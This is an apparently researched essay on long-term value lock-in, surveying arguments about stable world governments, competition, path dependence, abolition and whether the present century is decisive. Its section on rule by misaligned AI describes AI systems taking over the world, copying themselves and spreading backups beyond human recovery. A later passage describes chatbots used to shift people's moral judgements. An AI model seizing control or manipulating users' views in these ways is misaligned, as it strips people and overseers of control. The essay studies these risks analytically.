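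But only someone who has already won has these advantages. A company in a race has to use the AI it can build in time, and if it wins, that AI may run the slow and careful project afterwards. Its copies would then share any disloyalty it had, so they could not fix it.

### Holding off everyone else

Natural disasters are a minor threat. The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization no sturdier than ours would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years, and one made of machines would be much sturdier. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power until it settled.

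People and disloyal AIs are harder to deal with because they can plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme precaution, in which a loyal AI watches every person at all times. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. A watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell by a factor of ten per decade, the watchers would cost $7 trillion a year after twenty years, and the economy might be much larger by then.

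They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. They worry most about hacking, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

MacAskill thinks a permanent dictatorship might not need to watch anyone. Most of its citizens would probably be AIs, and it could design them to approve of the regime. It might also be able to choose the preferences of human children. People who can edit their own minds could also make a belief permanent. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member might do the same to prove loyalty.

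### What the paper claims, and how firmly

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AIs could stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it would not have to change. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and the civilization might encounter aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

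These figures are about what people could build. The paper says little about whether anyone would, and allows that almost nobody may want an institution they could not change later. Someone can accept all of its technical claims and still think a permanent singleton very unlikely.

The paper's definition of lock-in includes cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly never will. This makes lock-in easier to reach than if change had to be impossible. It also means the term covers some outcomes that people would be content with, such as lasting protection for basic human rights.

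### Rot

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) objected that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software is immortal too but degrades over time. Immortality doesn't produce a takeover either, because immortal beings can compete with one another. Lock-in of this kind therefore needs a power that keeps its own values fixed and imposes them everywhere. The only route Hanson sees to this is a sudden leap by one AI, which he has doubted since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

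Another of his essays, *Will World Government Rot?*, explains the decay. Programmers keep altering software to suit new hardware and new customers, and once-separate parts come to depend on each other. Each change then takes more work than the last, until someone throws the system away and writes a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, although the emperor Justinian managed to simplify Roman law. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he takes to show that ancient states decayed as they aged.

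A world government could decay without collapsing. Hanson notes that older firms grow more slowly than young ones but do not seem to die at a higher rate. Customers can leave a firm that does badly for a rival, but a world government has no rival and might carry on badly for a very long time. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that where strong government protects people from competition, their culture can drift further into dysfunction before anything corrects it. A reader of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *decoupling deliberation from competition* fears that reasoning could drift in the same way, since Europe's Enlightenment standards spread largely by conquest or by people's efforts to avoid it.

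The comparison with software applies best to an institution that keeps adapting, because programs rot when people change them to fit a changing world. An exact copy of the original does not rot, but it may no longer suit the world it has to govern. A lasting regime can accept some drift, or it can also keep the world from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* admits that preventing change has a drawback, because a civilization that stopped developing technology too early could not leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, one or two billion years from now.

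Hanson accepts that lock-in is possible, so the disagreement is mostly about what would cause it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but he worries about futarchy, his system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A futarchy with the goal of preserving itself might be very good at blocking rivals, even as its people dwindled comfortably towards extinction. In his review of MacAskill, he also warned that a central power strong enough to limit competition and keep humanity's options open could itself fix values permanently.

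His last objection is that any power that ruled the Earth would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. *AGI and Lock-in* also puts that meeting billions of years away and names aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt a settled order. No one can therefore claim with confidence that an end state would last trillions of years. But a billion years is thousands of times as long as our species has existed, and few people would call an outcome that lasted so long temporary.

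### Rule by misaligned AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world if companies deploy AGI widely before anyone can align it. They leave open whether such rule would be stable. Much of their reasoning about aligned AI also applies to misaligned AI, which could copy itself, spread its backups and survive an asteroid winter just as well. People would have little chance of taking power back once machines did all the important work.

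The AI's own goals are less secure. Its makers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would not automatically know how to do better with its successors. It might refuse to change its values, like Gandhi in Yudkowsky's example, and still build a more capable system that did not share them. It could avoid this danger by never improving itself, but it might then lose to another AI that did. Several misaligned systems might also fight each other.

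The loss of human control therefore looks more durable than any particular set of machine goals. Replacing one machine ruler with another might make little difference to people who had already lost control, but it could greatly affect what the universe eventually contains. MacAskill points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. Whether that outcome would be terrible in the long run depends on how that civilization compares with the one humans might have built, which the absence of humans alone does not settle.

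### Several powers that share space

A stable order could have more than one ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could write a treaty into the AI that runs both their armies, so that neither could break it. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that everyone could keep what they had.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the 2015 Underhanded C Contest to show how hard the treaty would be to build. The contest asked programmers to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Two rivals building an AI to enforce their treaty would have to rule out such tricks in a system far harder to read than an ordinary program.

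Defence may have better prospects, at least between the stars. If nobody can capture a settled star system, the first distribution of systems could last indefinitely. The systems would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began under a "finders keepers" rule, or to whoever was richest if they were auctioned. Settlement could start soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill says a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

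Defence would have to be extraordinarily good for the end states to last. If each system had a one in a million chance per year of falling to an attacker, half would have fallen after about 690,000 years. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons or defences left to invent, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would then have the advantage.

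A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one actor could dominate even the solar system permanently, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation causes constant damage. The same obstacles might help several powers stay independent. The expansion of the universe would eventually help them too. According to a prediction cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, travellers about 150 billion years from now will be able to reach only the nearest few dozen galaxies, so whoever holds such a cluster by then will never face an outsider again.

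### Endless competition

If no agreement, ruler or defensive advantage stops the contest, the result could be what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over land. Software minds could evolve much faster than farming societies did, because they could copy and edit themselves. They might come to enjoy work more or fear failure more. In an extreme case that Bostrom imagined, they would stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

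Hanson treats endless competition as a second way in which values could become fixed. Although the competitors keep changing, selection can push them in a predictable direction, and once technology stopped advancing, whatever worked best at that level could stay dominant indefinitely. People today may underrate this possibility because they live in an unusual time, when wealth has been growing faster than population. That leaves plenty of room for customs that do nothing to help a country compete, but the room could disappear if wealth stops growing and population doesn't.

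Competition might still end in any of three ways: a world government could suppress it, the competitors could agree to restrain themselves, or defence could become strong enough for people to ignore their rivals. The Andaman Islanders could go on hunting and gathering because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

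P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if neither of the others)

Someone who puts each factor at 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI first. To bring the product below 1%, they would need to be almost 80% sure that each safeguard would hold, given that the others had failed. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures and wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

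The safeguards would also have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the next billion years, and the competition could start again. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, raises a similar objection. If several immortal rulers with conflicting values fight until some are gone, the reader argues, natural selection continues and the future is no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. This objection holds if the rulers can destroy one another, but it is much weaker if each is safe behind its own defences.

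### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent even if it lacked the means of permanent rule at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that will very probably stay in power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knew how to build a permanent regime, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to pass it. One of his examples is the American founders. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, some of the values in its constitution may last for an extremely long time.

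How well this works depends on what "very probably" means. Suppose each term in power is twice as long as the one before. One regime has a 10% chance of falling in every term, while another's risk starts at 10% and halves with each term.

| Terms completed | Total years in power | Chance of still ruling, 10% risk in every term | Chance of still ruling, risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
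| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 37 | 1.4 trillion | 2% | 81% |

The weaker regime is bound to fall eventually, but it has about a one in six chance of ruling for more than a million years. Doubling the terms at all is difficult because the yearly danger must keep halving. If Hanson is right, ancient states became less secure as they aged, so the argument depends on AGI reversing that pattern within the first few terms.

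As for motive, MacAskill thinks people with power generally try to keep it and suppress rival beliefs. In the Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229, Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to think further ahead. A liberal government might also feel obliged to make its principles permanent, in case a fascist government later came to power.

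### How likely is it?

Based on both feasibility and motive, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This could mean, for example, a one in three chance that everything is settled by 2100, or near certainty that a third of the variance disappears and the rest remains. These are very different predictions, and his estimate is consistent with both. In either case, one of the leading proponents of the lock-in argument expects about two-thirds of the variance, on average, to remain at the end of the century.

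Karnofsky is more cautious. In his 2021 essay *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he is far from confident in it. He agrees that technology could remove several sources of instability: ageing, population change, natural shocks and governments' limited control over events. Competition between societies seems to him the source most likely to remain.

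He sorts possible long-run futures into three kinds. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it likes. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues, and the most ambitious and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy. In "true dynamism", the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevent the other two.

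He thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He adds that if all three futures are possible and events this century determine which one happens, this would be the most important century even if the outcome were true dynamism.

That last step requires true dynamism to last once people have chosen it. But Karnofsky himself observes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, and a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. An open future would then be unstable, and every generation would have to defend it. People could spare their descendants that work only by setting up safeguards that nobody could ever remove, which would also be a form of lock-in.

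## Is the outcome still open?

Karnofsky's three kinds of long-run future make this century important only if more than one of them is still possible and people's actions affect which one happens. Many thoughtful people doubt that both conditions hold.

Some people think the outcome is already fixed. They may believe that competition will reward the same behaviour whatever anyone wants, that any ruler who thinks for long enough will arrive at the same values, or that AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Others think the future will always be unpredictable. The turning-point argument holds only if the outcome is open now and will become fixed later.

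"Open" can also mean that the outcome could vary, that someone can change it, or that they can tell which direction would be better. An outcome can be open in one of these senses and not in another, as the weather shows. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, and a butterfly might make the difference, but nobody can use that sensitivity to arrange a dry day. January will also be colder than July however much the days vary, so a system can be unpredictable in its details and still be heading for a fixed result.

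### An urn that settles

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process whose outcome is open at first and gradually becomes settled. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls changes a lot at first, because each new ball is a large part of the total, but later it hardly moves. At the start, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, which gives a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 29 percentage points.

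The table shows what happens if the urn reaches each size with equal numbers of red and blue balls. The last column shows how much adding one red ball at that point would raise the expected final share of red.

| Balls in the urn, evenly split | Standard deviation of the final share | Effect of one extra red ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

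With 100 balls in the urn, the final share will very probably lie between 40% and 60%. The spread is still about a sixth of what it was at the start, but adding a ball now has 97% less influence on the outcome. People in a process like this lose most of their power to change the outcome well before it is settled.

The earliest draws strongly affect the outcome. The first alone removes a third of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, so he is in effect treating the whole century as roughly the first draw from the urn.

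Unlike a pen balanced on its tip, the urn has no tendency to move further in the direction it has already gone, because its expected final share always equals its present share. The share moves easily at first and then gradually settles. The outcome can therefore depend on early events even if small differences do not grow.

### One option takes all

Both colours normally survive in the urn. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist Arthur (1989), describes a process in which one option takes everything. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares this process to a pencil balanced on its point, 25 years before Yudkowsky's chapter.

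Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology gets better as more people adopt it. If A gets far enough ahead, every later customer chooses A, including those who would have preferred B.

Suppose lock-in happens when either technology leads by ten customers. The lead moves up or down by one at random until it reaches ten on one side, which takes 100 customers on average. Before lock-in, A's chance of winning is its lead plus ten, divided by twenty, so one extra customer for A raises that chance by five percentage points, whether that customer comes first or five-hundredth. After lock-in an extra customer has no effect, whereas in the urn influence fades gradually.

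The result changes if customers lean slightly towards A.

| Lead needed for lock-in | A's chance if 50% prefer it | If 51% prefer it | If 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 customers | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 30 customers | 50% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 100 customers | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Luck matters a great deal if a small lead is enough to lock in the result, but in a long contest a 51% preference is nearly enough to decide it. Increasing returns therefore don't guarantee an open outcome. Anyone who says small events will decide the future has to argue that lock-in comes quickly or that the underlying forces are very evenly balanced.

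There are fewer clear historical examples of path dependence than one might hope. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, cites the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder as inferior technologies that won. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. Pierson's *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000) applied the idea to politics, where some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse once they have begun. Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) complained that people applied the term to almost any process in which they could claim to find increasing returns.

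Arthur's definition of a small event, as one the observer does not know about, also raises a difficulty. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog that runs into the road at the right moment might determine which side everyone ends up on. Someone who knew about every dog could predict the result, but nobody does. If such events determine the long-run future, the outcome is open but nobody controls it.

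### Has competition already decided?

Assadi takes seriously the idea that selection, rather than choice, determines outcomes, and farming is his best example. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, and in most places farmers went on to displace foragers. Luck probably had little to do with it, because the result was similar across these separate regions.

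Modern history looks less constrained by competition. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and would help them compete. Some features of religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries while giving their followers no obvious advantage. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

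One explanation is that selection has not had time to work, because technology has been changing so fast that a custom suited to one period is out of date before it can spread. This protection from selection would end if technology stopped advancing.

Even so, selection decides the outcome only if people fail to restrain it, and they can sometimes restrain it without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves. Countries find this harder because they can't guarantee that they will keep their promises. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could avoid the war by giving it 60% of the disputed land. But the land would make that country stronger, and it may then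 ask for more. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country would pay a large deposit and lose it if it cheated, and he suggests that peace treaties could work the same way.

Assadi is wary of concluding that people should try to stop competition from shaping the future. Those who fear that outcome probably do so because they think leaders have little power over history, and this belief should also make them doubt that their own efforts will help. He measures what an effort can achieve by how much it would lower the probability of a bad outcome. If each of his three safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that competition decides everything is at least 12.5%. If a large diplomatic effort cut the chance that coordination fails from 50% to 45%, that minimum would fall to 11.25%. This small change would matter a lot if the stakes are as high as the turning-point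 argument says.

### Would everyone come to agree?

On a more optimistic version of the fixed-outcome view, people will find out what is good and do it whoever is in charge, so it hardly matters who wins. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of people who read the drafts believed that even a global dictator would do this.

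MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are probably wrong. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but those things are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who start in the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but probably not after a hundred miles. Similarly, someone who wants the most pleasure possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer will both support hospitals, but with far greater wealth and technology they might build very different worlds.

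Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either. Many countries have moved towards liberal and democratic values, but Forethought offers three explanations that give no reason to expect this trend to continue. One wave of liberal ideas may have won by chance. Industrial economies may have favoured liberal societies, but might stop doing so once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to trade and avoid war. Mormon views on polygamy may have changed in a similar way. In 1890 the church's president, under heavy pressure from the American government, received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

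They also argue that the nature of morality offers little reassurance. If moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who discover them decline to act on them. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently.

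This argument is strongest against the idea that nearly everyone will agree on one precise goal. It is weaker if many futures are about equally good, because rough agreement would then be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the best futures are a narrow target, and they defend this assumption in a separate essay.

They put more hope in bargaining. A collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's head on it can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's money, because other people care less about them. A minority that cared about distant galaxies might similarly get them by letting everyone else have the Milky Way. But bargaining can also involve threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care pay.

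Bargaining also works only if people with good values have something to offer. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the right view, and that the people in power are a random sample. A ruling group of ten has a 1% chance of including such a person. A group of a thousand has a 63% chance, and a group of ten thousand is almost certain to include one. So even someone who expects a fair amount of moral agreement should care how many people hold power when the important decisions are made.

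### Near-certain doom

Yudkowsky's image of a pen that could fall either way left the outcome open, but he has since become far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not claim that anyone has to build it, and they call for an international agreement not to. On this view, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether governments stop the work.

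Someone who also thinks governments will certainly fail to stop it can expect to do much less to change the outcome. Suppose a project improves the odds of survival by a tenth. If the odds were even, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 52.4%. If the chance was only 1%, it rises to about 1.1%. The gain is more than twenty times as large when the odds are even. An optimist who is 99% sure that all will be well can expect to add equally little.

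But few people can justify putting the chance of doom as high as 99%. Someone who gives equal weight to an adviser who says 99% and one who says 20% should put it at about 60%. At 60%, effort can still achieve almost as much as it could at 50%.

### Abolition as a test

Historians cannot rerun history, so they study an event's causes to argue about whether it was inevitable. The abolition of slavery is the case that people who write about the long-run future discuss most, because slavery was common for thousands of years and is now illegal almost everywhere.

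One side thinks economic change made abolition more or less inevitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies lost importance and industry took their place. On this view, the campaigners mattered less than the growth of industry, and another country would eventually have led the way if Britain hadn't.

The other side points to how much Britain gave up to end the slave trade. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued that the British trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. The abolition movement began with a committee of twelve men in 1787, nine of them Quakers. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the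 movement owed much to the crisis of the American Revolution, which made slavery a useful subject for people who wanted to show that Britain was virtuous. Without the Revolution or the Quakers, the movement might have started much later or never grown.

Almost every country eventually abolished slavery, but this is weaker evidence that abolition had to happen than it seems. Many countries abolished it partly because of British pressure, which Forethought lists among its examples of conformity. Suppose someone begins undecided between the theory that each country was bound to abolish slavery and the theory that each had an even chance of doing so. Twenty independent abolitions would favour the first theory by about a million to one. If one country abolished slavery and the other nineteen simply followed it, the evidence would favour that theory by only two to one.

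The true figure lies somewhere between these two. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, so Britain was not the only starting point, although the people involved often read the same books and shared a religion. Abolition could also be reversed. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in a modern industrial economy, so industry does not by itself end forced labour.

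The evidence seems to fit a middle view, in which economic growth made abolition easier and campaigners affected when and where it came. A delay of a century would have been a catastrophe for millions of people, but it would not have changed the long-run future unless something had made slavery permanent in the meantime. The turning-point argument therefore depends on lock-in as well as influence. If AGI had arrived in 1750, the men who controlled it might have locked in their values before the Quakers could persuade others to oppose slavery.

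### Six hundred years of persistence

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of early events last. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had murdered their Jewish inhabitants during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns that had not. Almost six hundred years later, the first group had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi party. Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries from which slave traders took the most people tend to be poorer today.

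Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) casts doubt on many such results. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so maps of unrelated things often match. Kelly replaced the historical causes in 27 published studies with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most cases the random pattern explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did.

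Neighbouring districts don't count as separate observations. Suppose a study covers 100 districts in ten groups, and the districts within each group are practically identical. The study effectively has ten observations, so its margin of error should be about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it would be with 100 separate ones. A result that seemed to have a 0.3% chance of arising by luck would actually have about a one in three chance.

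Kelly's critique shows that many of the published estimates can't separate lasting effects of the past from the effects of geography, though such lasting effects may still exist. Even the better results only partly support the turning-point argument. Voigtländer and Voth found that hatred persisted less in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, so contact with outsiders seems to wear old patterns down. Long persistence is evidence that early events matter, but not that anyone can choose their effects, since the people who started these patterns had no idea what their towns would be like in 1928.

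### Opinions that go round in circles

Language models might close off options more quickly, because hundreds of millions of people consult a handful of systems that learned from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity. Everyone keeps making their own measurements. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂.

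The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. A user tells the AI what they think, and the AI mixes this into its answer. The user takes the answer as independent support, becomes more confident and tells the AI so. Each trip round the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the product is below 1, the echo dies away and fresh measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group settles permanently on a wrong answer. At a product of 1.1, the echo grows 117-fold over fifty trips. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 each are enough to push the product above 1.

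The proof shows only that the group will miss the exact truth. The error might be very small, since the evidence a hundred people gather early on can be quite good. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other or learn to trust the AI less.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people, who consulted an adviser whose only information was what they had told it. On all four topics tested, the simulated people's opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. This shows how language models behave when told to act like people, but real people may behave differently.

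Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT over a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time with GPT-4 but more varied with GPT-3.5. The trend in variety also turned downwards when new versions of the models arrived. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of the updates' effect showed less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

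Later work gives reasons for caution. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. These participants' values shifted towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with those of people who only read a fixed AI text. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without the AI. Participants' values and advice also did not become detectably more alike.

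Whether such nudges add up depends on how fast they fade. If half of a 0.4 shift remained by the next conversation, the total shift would level off at 0.8 over repeated conversations. If none of it faded, ten conversations would produce a shift of 4. In this experiment, nearly all of the shift faded, so the values themselves probably barely moved. But someone who asks an AI before every important decision would make each one while the shift was still in effect.

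The models may also be less uniform than people feared. An earlier study called them an "Artificial Hivemind" that kept producing the same few ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier study's measure often treated different ideas as near-copies merely because they answered the same question. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers still included a river, but asking in a different way reliably produced more variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that changing people's incentives also made their AI-assisted writing markedly more varied, largely because of their own edits.

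So far language models show little sign of fixing human opinion in place by accident, but somebody might use them to do it on purpose. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot set up to shift people's moral judgements shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A company that controls a popular model could try the same thing on a billion people, so it may have far more influence over the outcome than any of its users.

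### Knowing which way to push

Being able to influence an outcome is useless to someone who doesn't know which actions would improve it. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to judging actions by all their consequences, because even a trivial act changes who meets whom, which children are born and everything those children go on to do.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that effects of this kind are not much of a worry. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. Since we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so, the two possibilities cancel out. She thought the hard cases were those with real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

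It is often hard to tell whether a measure would make the arrival of machine intelligence go better or worse. Nielsen argues that making AI safer also makes it a better product and speeds up its development. A world government could stop competition from deciding the future, but Assadi warns that it could also become a lasting tyranny.

If someone judges correctly which direction is better with probability q, their expected effect is 2q − 1 times what it would be if they were always right. That is a fifth at 60% and a fiftieth at 51%, and at 45% they do more harm than good on average. Someone who can only say that q lies between 40% and 60% can't tell whether they should act at all.

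Lock-in makes part of this problem easier. Suppose events have a 20% chance in each decade of reversing the direction of whatever someone achieved, so that the expected effect shrinks to 60% of its size every ten years. If history stays unpredictable, only 0.6% of the effect is left after a century, but if the outcome locks in after thirty years, 22% survives and lasts as long as the end state does. Someone who expects an early lock-in therefore needs to predict events only up to that point, which is still difficult but much easier than predicting the next million years.

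They would still have to know which end state is better. The abolitionists had an easier task, because they could see that enslaved people would be better off free, whatever happened in later centuries. Few questions about digital minds or the use of other galaxies are as clear. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1% as good as it could be. After reading arguments on the other side, he raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5 to 10%. Since arguments alone changed his estimate this much, it may well change again.

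In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that we have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like. Avoiding the worst ones is not straightforward either. He notes that many people who work on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale have concluded that they are clueless, because it is so hard to find anything that reliably helps. He proposes aiming for a society that can still work out which future to pursue, since this takes less foresight than choosing the future now.

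## Is the decisive period now?

We might do best to let later generations choose which future to aim for, if they will understand the options better than we do and the choice can wait. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it could wait a few centuries at most. In 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In a 2015 talk he said that if nobody else in the observable universe is intelligent, this may be the most critical time in the history of the universe, because only we could start a civilization that fills the galaxy.

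Parfit stated this view without arguing for it at length. MacAskill tried to make it precise enough to test in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. Influence therefore depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had enormous influence even if they did nothing.

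On this definition, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, say the top million out of an astronomical number. That is a stronger claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or leave it to later generations. If a later century will offer better opportunities and savings can last until then, the fact that our own century is very important isn't enough reason to spend now.

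### One century in 10,000

Suppose humanity has 10,000 centuries ahead of it, one of them is the most influential, and each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that it is this century is then 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change those odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its chance if the claim is false)

Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 10% means raising the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:9, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 1,100. MacAskill points out that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies them by about 3. It would take six or seven such trials, all independent and supporting the same conclusion, to reach 1,100.

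His own figures give much longer odds. If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. The chance that any given person is among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million, and the evidence would have to favour the claim by about 11 million to one.

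People rightly believe some very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody doubts the order they see on the table. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, people suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is like the perfect sequence, because faulty reasoning would explain so well why people believe it. Events close to us seem more important than distant ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to believe that the danger is high.

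### Other starting points

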